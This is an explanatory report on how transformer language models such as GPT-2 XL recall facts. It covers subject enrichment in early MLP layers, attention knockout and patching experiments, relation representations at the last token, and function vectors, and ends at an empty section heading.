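# How language models read out a fact: relation information at the last token and attribute extraction by attention heads

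## Which parts of a language model take part in recalling a fact?

Large language models can complete factual sentences. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Apple". Apple doesn't appear in the prompt, so the name must come from the model's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this factual recall and study it as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a trained network's computation from its weights and intermediate values. Understanding recall better might help explain why models state falsehoods and how an engineer could correct a single outdated fact.

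A fact such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple" has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the network has to combine them because neither is enough alone. Beats Music has a country and a line of business as well as an owner, and many companies own things. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the architecture doesn't determine at which layer or word this happens, or which kind of component does it.

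### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits unusual names into several, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". For simplicity, this section counts each word in "Beats Music is owned by" as one token. Of the five positions, the two that matter most are "Music", the last subject token, and "by", the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next.

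Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, which the model looks up in a table of embeddings. The vector then passes through 48 layers. Every layer contains an attention part and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and each of them computes an update and adds it to the vector:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention update and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP update. (This formula and those below leave out bias terms and a normalisation step.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so what one layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer subtracts it, and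 a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of single components.

The vector at "by" initially contains no information about Beats Music. An MLP layer cannot add any, because it processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. "Music" can therefore take in information from "Beats", but not the reverse, which makes the last subject token the natural place for the model to assemble the whole name.

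The same restriction has a less obvious consequence. At "Music" the network has not yet processed "is owned by", and no later computation can send the relation back there. Whatever the model adds to the vector at "Music" has to be the same whether the sentence goes on to ask for the owner, the founder or the country. (If the relation comes first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is", the restriction does not apply.)

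### What an attention head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, 25 in GPT-2 XL, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up. For one head, the output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The sum runs over all positions $j$ that the head can draw from. If $i$ is "by" and $j$ is "Music", the contribution of "Music" is the product of an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, the vector $x_j$ at "Music" and the OV matrix $W_{OV}$. The attention weight is between 0 and 1, and the larger it is, the more the head attends to "Music". The OV matrix consists of fixed parameters and determines what the head adds at "by" for a given vector at "Music".

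The attention weight comes from a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The QK matrix $W_{QK}$ compares the vector at "by" with the vector at "Music" and produces a score. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps it in a convenient range, where $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. A softmax then turns the scores for all available positions into weights that sum to one. Both matrices are limited to $d_h$ dimensions, so a single head can move only a small part of what the vector at "Music" contains.

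As Elhage and colleagues stress, these formulas separate where a head attends from what it writes. The vector at "by" affects the score, and therefore the weight, but not the product $x_j W_{OV}$. Depending on the question, a head can thus contribute more or less of what its OV matrix extracts from "Music", but it cannot extract the owner for one question and the country for another. The relation can therefore select among the attributes of Beats Music only by shifting attention within and among heads, or through later components that act on the heads' outputs.

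### What an MLP layer computes

An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second large matrix. One can write its output as a sum over its neurons:

$$m = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each neuron $u$ has a key vector $k_u$ and a value vector $v_u$. The function $g$ returns roughly zero for negative inputs. If the incoming vector matches the key, the neuron is active and the layer adds the value vector to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. For this reason, many researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this view in detail.

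*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) illustrates the arithmetic with an invented example. One direction in the vector space stands for the first name Michael, another stands for the surname Jordan, and a neuron's key is the sum of the two. A vector that encodes "Michael Jordan" gives a match of 2, and one that encodes "Michael Phelps" gives 1. The neuron then subtracts 1 as a bias and sets negative results to zero, so it is active only for Michael Jordan. If its value vector is the direction for basketball, the layer has in effect stored a fact. Sanderson and Sun warn that single neurons in real networks very rarely stand for one clean feature, probably because a network represents many more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

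Geva and colleagues found something like this for Beats Music. They looked for the value vectors that contributed most to the updates at the last subject token in the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL. One of them, in layer 20, promotes the tokens "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS", "cloud" and "software". It resembles a set of words about consumer technology in which Apple is prominent, which is less specific than a stored statement that Apple owns Beats Music. The researchers found such cases by hand and did not count how common they are.

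### Tools for inspecting the computation

The output layer turns the final vector at "by" into a prediction. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_U$ with one column per token in the vocabulary, which gives a score, or logit, for every token. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. "Apple" gets the highest probability if its column has the largest dot product with the final vector.

The logit lens applies this same output layer to a vector from the middle of the network. This ranks the vocabulary, and the top tokens give a rough idea of what the vector contains. The method works because all layers add to the same stream, but an early layer may not encode information in the form that the output layer needs. A low rank for "Apple" therefore does not prove that the information is missing. In some models, the logit lens returns implausible tokens for much of the network's depth.

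Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the final vector is a sum. Multiply one component's output at the last token by the column for "Apple", and the result is the amount by which that component raises or lowers Apple's logit. For an attention head one can go further and split the amount by source position. The share that a head takes from "Music" is

$$\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_{\text{Apple}}$$

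where $u_{\text{Apple}}$ is the column of $W_U$ for "Apple". The word "direct" is a real limitation. If a head writes something that a later MLP layer converts into "Apple", the head receives no credit for the conversion.

Both of these methods describe a run of the model without interfering with it, whereas activation patching changes the model's internal vectors during the run. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is Apple, and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on "YouTube is owned by", whose answer is Google, but replaces one vector, such as the one at the last subject token in layer 15, with the corresponding vector from the first run. If the answer changes from Google to Apple, that vector was enough to cause the difference. A related intervention, attention knockout, blocks one position from attending to another.

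Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used an early form of patching on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original value of one internal vector at a time. Restoring only the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect.

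Ferrando and colleagues note that intervening with noise or zeros can push a network into states that never arise in ordinary use, and that other components sometimes compensate for the one being tested. An effect after patching is therefore good evidence that a component can matter, but somewhat weaker evidence of its usual role.

### Subject enrichment

The patching results point to the last subject token and its MLP layers, but don't show what those layers add. To investigate this, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to inspect the top 50 tokens at the last subject token after each layer, on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For the subject "iPod Classic", layer 25 gives general product words such as "Edition", "Series" and "Mini". By layer 35, the list includes "iPod", "Bluetooth", "Apple" and "iPhone".

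To measure this over many subjects, they needed a list of related words for each. They retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and kept those that mention it by name (58 on average). They then split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, very short tokens and common words. This left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that belong to this set.

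The rate climbs through the layers at the last subject token and gets close to 50% near the top. In the middle and upper layers, it is substantially lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the last token of the prompt, so the high rate is specific to the last subject token. The token embeddings do not explain it. Averaging a subject's token embeddings gives a rate of 4.1%, and using the best single token of each name gives only 19.3% on average.

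The researchers then set the updates at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the rate again at layer 40. Zeroing early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88%, which would take a rate of 50% down to 6%, while zeroing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. They call the process subject enrichment and attribute it mainly to the early MLP layers. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and a slightly different layout, showed similar trends.

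The attributes rate is a loose measure. It counts any token that occurs in dozens of paragraphs about the subject, whether or not the token states a fact about it, and it doesn't show whether the 50 tokens include the attribute the prompt asks for. The rate also relies on the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, so part of the increase could come from representations becoming easier for the lens to read rather than gaining information. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it can hardly explain the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate. Further support comes from Meng and colleagues, who used patching instead of the logit lens and also found MLP layers dominant at the last subject token.

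### The three-stage account

After enrichment, the vector at "Music" contains many attributes but doesn't indicate which one answers the prompt. The leading account of recall adds two more stages to resolve this. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "canonical picture" along these lines, and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports activity at the same two sites, early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last token, in every text-only model tested. But Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, start from the same three stages and conclude that researchers are still far from understanding how models store and retrieve knowledge.

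The hypothesis is that the model recalls the fact in three steps. In subject enrichment, early layers, especially their MLP layers, add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music". In relation propagation, attention carries information about which attribute to recall to the last token, "by". In attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to read "Apple" from the enriched vector at "Music" and write it at "by".

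## When does information about the relation and the subject reach the last token?

The three-stage account implies that information about the relation must reach the last token, "by", before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout. They blocked attention from the last token to earlier words, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

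### How attention knockout works

Before the softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights, the model adds a mask entry $M_{ij}$ to each score:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

Normally, the entry is zero if $j$ is the current position or an earlier one, and minus infinity if $j$ is a later position, which prevents attention to later tokens. Knockout sets additional entries to minus infinity. For example, to block attention from "by" to "Music" in layer 30, a researcher sets the entry for that pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of the layer. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weight is zero and no information passes directly from "Music" to "by" in that layer.

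Blocking a single layer may do little if neighbouring layers can read the same information. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of adjacent layers, nine out of 48 in GPT-2 XL and five out of 28 in GPT-J. For each position of the window, they measured the relative change in the answer's probability from an untouched run, which gives a curve over the depth of the network. If the probability of "Apple" falls from 50% to 20%, for example, the drop is 60%. The rest of the model keeps running, so the early MLP layers still enrich "Music", and "owned" can still read it.

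Blocking the last token's attention to some positions also amplifies what it receives from the others, because a head's weights must sum to one. If a head normally gives 60% of its attention to "Beats" and "Music", blocking both multiplies its weight on every remaining position by 2.5.

Causal tracing, the noise-and-restore experiment of Meng and colleagues, identifies vectors that hold enough information to bring back the right answer, while knockout shows where information moves. The two methods can therefore point to different layers without contradicting each other. If the vector at "Music" contained what the model needs by layer 15, but that information reached "by" only at layer 30, tracing would point to layer 15 and knockout to layer 30.

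### Two drops at different depths

The experiments used the same 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL as the enrichment experiments, and 1,199 prompts for GPT-J that it completes correctly. All came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that Meng and colleagues built. A completion counted as correct if it matched the first token of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which in the running example are "is" and "owned", lowered it by 35 to 45%, and in both models this effect peaked in earlier layers. Similar drops occur in Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports a drop of up to 50% for non-subject tokens in early-middle layers, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information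 Flow* (2025) reports a notable drop for the subject in later layers.

The window size was an arbitrary choice, so Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows had a larger effect, but the two sites stayed where they were. The exception was a one-layer window in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the non-subject tokens made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the model processes relation information over several layers. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that when one layer is blocked, the next can still transfer the relation information. Either way, the method can't identify the particular layer where the transfer happens, and a window of 21 layers covers almost half of GPT-2 XL.

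They also checked which part of the subject matters by blocking all but one of its tokens. When the last subject token was among those blocked, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100%. When it was the one left open, the prediction usually survived. This is expected if the model assembles the whole name at "Music".

### The first position distorts the size of the drops

When the relation came before the subject in the prompt, blocking the subject still hurt the prediction in the same layers, but blocking the relation words did more damage, and did so across all layers. Geva and colleagues traced this to a peculiarity of GPT-like models, in which blocking the first position of a prompt usually hurts the prediction, whichever word is there.

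Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, offer a likely reason. In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average in most of the upper layers. Erasing the identity of the first token left this figure unchanged. Replacing its position vector with that of the second position cut it to under 2%. The heads attend there because of the position and not because of the word. Blocking it forces more than half of a typical head's attention onto other words, which could easily damage the prediction even if the first position held no useful information at all. (Other architectures show the same habit but must produce it in some other way, so the explanation may not carry over in detail.)

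Geva and colleagues reran their experiment without ever blocking attention to the first position. The largest drop from blocking the subject tokens shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the non-subject tokens shrank from about 20% to under 5%. Both groups still had clear peaks at different layers, so the correction changed the order less than the magnitudes. The corrected 40% may be somewhat too low, because a one-token subject at the start of a prompt is never blocked in this version.

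### Does the relation really arrive first?

A drop in either curve shows where blocking a connection causes a loss that later layers can't make up for, which may not be where the information first arrives. Suppose "by" read some information about Beats Music in layer 10 and could read it again in layer 30. Blocking layer 10 would then not hurt the prediction, and the curve would look just as it does. The late drop therefore shows that the model depends on reading the subject late, but it doesn't rule out earlier reading. The early drop for the relation is more informative, because the prediction gets worse even though "by" could still read "owned" in later layers. Apparently the relation has to reach "by" in time for a later step.

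A gradient-based check supports the same conclusion. At each layer, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at each position by the gradient of the answer's logit, which estimates how much that position contributes to the answer at that layer. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the subject stayed relevant until deep into the network. On average over the dataset, the subject tokens stayed relevant through about the first two thirds of the layers.

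*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) provides more direct evidence by replacing the last token's vector instead of blocking connections. In one test, the model processes "The capital of France is", but at one layer the last token's vector is replaced with the one from a run on "The official language of France is". If the model then answers "French", the relation information in that vector controls the answer, even though later layers can still read the word "capital" in the prompt. In a companion test, the replacement comes from "The capital of Japan is", and the answer "Tokyo" would show that the subject information in the vector controls the answer. Agarwal tested every other layer and counted control as starting at the first of two consecutive tested layers where the replacement worked in more than 40% of cases.

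| Model | Layers | Relation in control from layer | Subject in control from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

Information about the relation reaches the last token 10 to 16 layers before information about the subject. The gap depends on the threshold and is only 4 to 10 layers at 50%, but the order was the same in every model at every threshold from 20% to 50%. Agarwal also tested whether the replaced vector already carries a finished answer. When Agarwal inserted the vector from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France, the models produced "French" in 79 to 86% of cases at the best layer, and "Japanese" in at most 11%. The middle-layer vector therefore encodes the request for a language but not a settled answer.

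In Agarwal's experiment, replacing the vector at the country's own position worked 90 to 100% of the time from the earliest layers. Agarwal concludes that the model has the subject's information early and only routes it late, which goes a bit further than the experiment shows. Swapping the vector for "France" in one of the first layers is nearly the same as typing a different country, so it would succeed whether or not the model had yet retrieved anything about the country. The experiment does show when the model stops reading from the country's position. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the country's vector stops working at around layers 18 to 20, where changing the last token's vector starts to work.

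All of Agarwal's templates put the relation before the subject, and several concern grammar ("The plural of cat is") rather than facts about the world. Knockout gives its cleanest result for the relation on prompts that start with the subject, such as "Beats Music is owned by", because the first position then belongs to the subject. The two methods therefore complement each other reasonably well.

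When part of the question comes before the subject, some of that information can reach the last token inside the subject's vector. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used knockout on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Stopping the subject tokens from reading the year hurt the answer in early-to-middle layers, and stopping the last token from reading it hurt the answer from the middle layers onward. They studied years, not relations, but "France" can read "capital" in the same way if "capital" comes first. The account of two separate flows, relation first and then subject, is therefore most accurate when the subject opens the prompt.

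### Information that goes around the block

Knockout blocks direct connections in only a few layers, so information from "Music" can still reach "by". It may get there before the blocked layers begin, or it may travel indirectly through "owned".

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have crossed in earlier layers. They reply that blocking a range of layers makes such leakage less likely, and that they aimed to find critical connections, which remain critical even if some information gets through elsewhere. This reply justifies concluding that the model depends on a connection if blocking it cuts the answer's probability by more than half. But leakage still matters for claims about when information arrives or which words carry which information.

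Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, observed the two-step route in Pythia 6.9B. One attention head at the last token attended only to the relation words in "plays the sport of", yet it favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation words from reading the subject, the head produced the same set of sports for every player, so the athlete's sport had evidently reached the relation words first. They ran a similar test on 18 combinations of head and prompt in the smaller Pythia-2.8b, measuring where the correct answer ranked in what the head took from the relation words. Blocking the relation words from reading the subject lowered the answer's rank in 11 combinations, raised it in three and left it unchanged in four. For one head and the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", Italy fell from first to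 78th. The sample is tiny and the effect uneven, but the results are enough to show that relation words can carry facts about the subject.

When the subject is blocked, some subject information can still reach the last token through the non-subject tokens, which may be part of the reason that the probability falls by 60% rather than 100%. Blocking the non-subject tokens removes some of this subject information along with the relation, so the resulting drop doesn't measure only the relation's importance.

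"Non-subject tokens" is also an imprecise stand-in for the relation in other ways. The group includes words outside the subject whether or not they help express the relation, and it leaves out the last token, which often does. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "by" is part of the relation and is at the last position from the start. Blocking attention cannot remove it, because the residual stream keeps the token's own embedding. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) improved the grouping by marking the relation tokens by hand. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a window of six layers, blocking the relation tokens and blocking the subject tokens both hurt performance in layers 10 to 20. Lu and colleagues do not report which came first, so their result confirms that both flows matter but does not establish their order.

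Redundancy also makes small drops hard to interpret. Hochman and colleagues found that for most facts they examined, the model could compute the attribute through an alternative set of layers at the subject's position. If the connections to the last token have similar backups, closing one that the model normally uses may cause only a small drop.

### Need without content

Keeping only correctly answered prompts is a standard and sensible way to study recall, but a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 XL and judged that the model probably answered 510 of them using such shortcuts. They also found 365 about subjects so obscure that the model was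 unlikely to have memorised the fact. When they built separate datasets for exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork, causal tracing and the analysis of information flow gave different results for each, so the published curves average over prompts that the model answers in different ways.

Knockout alone cannot distinguish a remembered fact from a shortcut, because both need the subject. A guess based on the sound of "Astrid Lindgren" still requires information about the name to reach the last token, so blocking that connection would lower the probability of "Sweden" just as it would for a remembered birthplace. Similarly, the drop in the middle-upper layers for Beats Music could occur whether attention delivers "Apple" itself or vaguer information about consumer electronics that later MLP layers turn into "Apple".

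## What does the last token carry about the relation before it reads the subject?

Agarwal's replacement test suggests that the vector at "by" first carries a request that would work for any company, such as "name the owner". Several other groups have tested this idea, and some have looked for the attention heads and neurons responsible for the request.

### Layers that carry only the relation

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for layers where the last token carries the relation and nothing about the subject. They assembled about 3,500 subject-attribute pairs from a dataset that other researchers had compiled to study how well linear maps approximate recall. The pairs covered 22 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. A typical prompt was "Given France, the capital of this country is",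 and they kept a pair only if the model predicted the next token correctly. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, their main model, 230 of 253 capitals passed this filter but only 67 of 298 chief executives.

They then applied the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues to the last token, one layer at a time. The subject effect is how much restoring the last token's vector raises the probability of "Paris" when noise is added to "France". The relation effect is the same measure when noise is added to the relation words.

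Mistral has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Averaged over all relations, the last token's vector showed neither effect in layers 0 to 3, only the relation effect in layers 4 to 15, and both effects from layer 16 on. In a Llama 2 chat model of similar size, the relation-only range was shorter, from layer 9 to 15. Logit lens results for the France prompt are consistent with this pattern. In Mistral, "city" is among the top tokens at layer 7 and ranks first at layer 16, and "Paris" ranks first at layer 27.

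When the relation came before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation effect still appeared in earlier layers than the subject effect, but the gap was smaller. For grammatical tasks such as forming the past tense, the relation effect no longer came first. The subject effect was strong from the first layer, while the relation effect grew gradually. Agarwal also tested past tenses and plurals, and found that the relation came first. However, Agarwal averaged these tasks with factual ones and counted only cases where the model's answer switched, whereas restoring a vector can show an effect even if the right answer only becomes more likely.

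### Moving the relation to another prompt

If the vectors in the middle layers carry only the relation, they should work for a different subject. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts such as these:

- Donor: "Given milk, the color of this food is" (white)
- Receiver: "Given blueberry, the taste of this food is"

They copied the last token's vectors from the donor prompt into the receiver prompt in every layer up to a chosen end point. If the model answers "blue", the transplant carried the request for a colour, and the later layers applied it to the blueberry. If it answers "white", the transplant carried milk as well. (No other position reads from the last token, so only the vector at the end point affects the next word. The test is therefore almost the same as Agarwal's replacement at a single layer.)

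They tested ten relations, using each of 11 subjects in turn as the donor for each relation. The table gives results for four of these relations. The first figure in each cell is the share of cases where the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject ("blue"), and the second is the share where it gave the donor's own answer ("white"). They number the layers from 1 here.

| Relation | Transplant ends in layers 5–8 | Ends in layers 9–17 | Ends in layers 18–32 |
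|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 7.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 3.5% | 3.3% / 94.1% |
| Country's currency | 5.0% / 0% | 91.3% / 4.1% | 6.3% / 95.3% |
| Athlete's sport | 5.6% / 0% | 82.3% / 2.9% | 5.3% / 88.3% |
| Product's company | 8.3% / 0% | 82.3% / 8.5% | 2.9% / 92.9% |

The other six relations gave similar numbers. So in the middle layers, the last token has a vector that carries the relation but not yet the subject. This report calls that vector a relation representation.

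The transplant rarely worked when it ended in layers 5 to 8, although the noise experiment had detected the relation there. Perhaps the vector contains only part of the relation at that depth, and the later layers can still read "taste" from the receiver prompt. So the last token contains some information about the relation at layers too early for its vector to determine the request.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had found the same behaviour in a wider set of tasks, most of which ask the model to retrieve an answer from the prompt. For example, the donor could be a story that ends with a question about the city, and the receiver a different story that ends with a question about the main character's name. In Pythia-2.8b, replacing the receiver's last-token vector with the donor's before layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model named the city in the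 receiver's story as accurately as it normally answers such questions. After layer 27, it named the city in the donor's story. They tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on up to 15 tasks each. In 98 of 106 model-task pairs, the model gave the answer to the donor's question about the receiver's story at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct answer.

The transplant worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector does not depend on the exact layout of the text. Variengien and Winsor also checked whether patching puts the network in an unnatural state. In Pythia-2.8b, they compared the later layers after a transplant with the same layers on an ordinary prompt that contained the receiver's story and the donor's question. The components' attention patterns and direct effects differed by less than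 12%.

### A relation vector with a bare subject

The receiver prompts described above each contained a request of their own. Wang and colleagues then tested prompts with no request, giving the model only "Given France," or "France-". They inserted a relation representation at the last token in the relation-only layers and checked whether the model produced the matching attribute. In both Mistral and Llama 2, accuracy was close to that of the full prompt for most relations and higher for a few. Accuracy also varied little with the subject of the prompt that supplied the representation.

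Two relations, a star's constellation and a company's chief executive, did clearly worse. The researchers call these relations complex but do not investigate further. One possible reason is that a bare subject has no relation words. Chughtai and colleagues found that, in a full prompt, the model can pass facts about the subject through those words. The model may also know facts about these two relations less well, since most of the chief executives had already failed the filter.

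The vectors can also override a question. The researchers inserted the relation representation for capitals while a model processed "What is the currency of Germany?", aiming for the answer "Berlin". Across 11 relations, the model gave the answer that matched the inserted relation in 72 to 92% of cases. Adding a sentence to the prompt instead, such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city", worked in at most 16% of cases. That rate is surprisingly low for a chat model, so the gap may partly reflect how the test scored the answers.

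Agarwal obtained a similar result by adding a vector instead of replacing one. The vector was the average difference between prompts with the same subject but different relations. Adding it in the middle layers switched the model to the intended relation in 62 to 77% of cases. Vectors for switching the subject worked in only 1 to 25% of cases in those layers, but in 43 to 95% in late layers.

### Vectors from worked examples

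A prompt can also convey a relation without naming it. A few-shot prompt such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" gives worked examples, from which the model infers that it should name a capital. Two groups of researchers independently found that the last token then carries a reusable vector for the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a vector that represents the task of naming a colour and contains nothing about corn, they first ran the examples with an unrelated final word, such as "Plum". They saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer, called it a task vector, and inserted it at the arrow in the prompt "Corn →". Across 18 tasks and several models, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of the full few-shot prompt. Without the vector, the short prompt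 reached 10 to 20%.

They also inserted a task vector while examples of a different task were still in the prompt. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from a task that formed "-ing" words, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the inserted vector determined the answer in 77% and 78% of cases. The last token evidently relies more on its own middle-layer vector than on attending to the examples again.

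Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to specific attention heads. For each head $h$, they averaged its output at the last token over many few-shot prompts for task $t$, which gives $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$. They then ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers ("Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo, Egypt:") and replaced one head's output with this average. If the probability of "Cairo" rose, the head had supplied information about the task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects:

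$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, the set $A$ contains ten of the model's 448 heads. Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the network, in prompts that contained a new word and no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. They counted only words that the model gets right when given ten examples. Adding the average of the whole last-token vector instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%.

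Function vectors work in ordinary sentences too. GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but adding the function vector for capitals makes it continue with Amsterdam.

### More than a list of likely answers

A relation representation might simply raise the scores of a whole category. If "by" raised the scores of company names and the subject raised the score of Apple, no component would have to use the relation to select which attribute of the subject to extract.

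The logit lens gives this idea some support. Todd and colleagues found that the function vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Wang and colleagues gave Mistral the prompt "Given Roberto Clemente, the sport that this athlete plays is". At layer 16, the top tokens include football, basketball, tennis and cricket. The correct answer, baseball, ranks first at layer 27.

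Todd and colleagues tested whether the words a function vector makes likely are enough to explain its effect. They replaced function vectors with new vectors constructed to match their 100 most likely tokens. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. Function vectors also had almost no effect when added in late layers, where a simple push towards city names should still work because the output layer is close. Later components apparently have to act on the vector, although for capitals the list of likely answers accounts for a good part of its effect. How far the relation's push and the subject's attributes simply add up depends on the heads that read them.

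### Do examples and instructions produce the same vector?

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" states its relation in words, as an instruction does. Function vectors are derived from examples, so they may not show how the model handles a prompt like this. In GPT-J, the attention heads used to build function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and a factual prompt has no such answers.

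Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion.

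Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap when they chose heads by applying the logit lens to each head's output and looking for words that describe the task. On average, 73% of the heads chosen this way for a task were the same for instructions and examples. One such head, in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is" and "companies" for "The company that produces Mini E is".

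The criterion is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens is on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. The head can't just be repeating the word "city" from the instruction, because it also gives "cities" for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only the subject, they recovered between 10% and 90% of normal performance, depending on the task.

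These results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues selected them by the words their outputs resemble. A model could therefore use some heads for both kinds of prompt and others for only one. A relation representation and a function vector play similar roles at the same position, but there is not yet enough evidence to treat them as the same vector.

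The strength of the signal also seems to matter. A model asked who produced the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, may answer with the film's title instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues found that the heads they studied produce weaker outputs on prompts that the model gets wrong. Replacing those outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts corrected some of the errors. Some false answers may therefore come from a weak signal rather than a missing fact.

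### Neurons for particular relations

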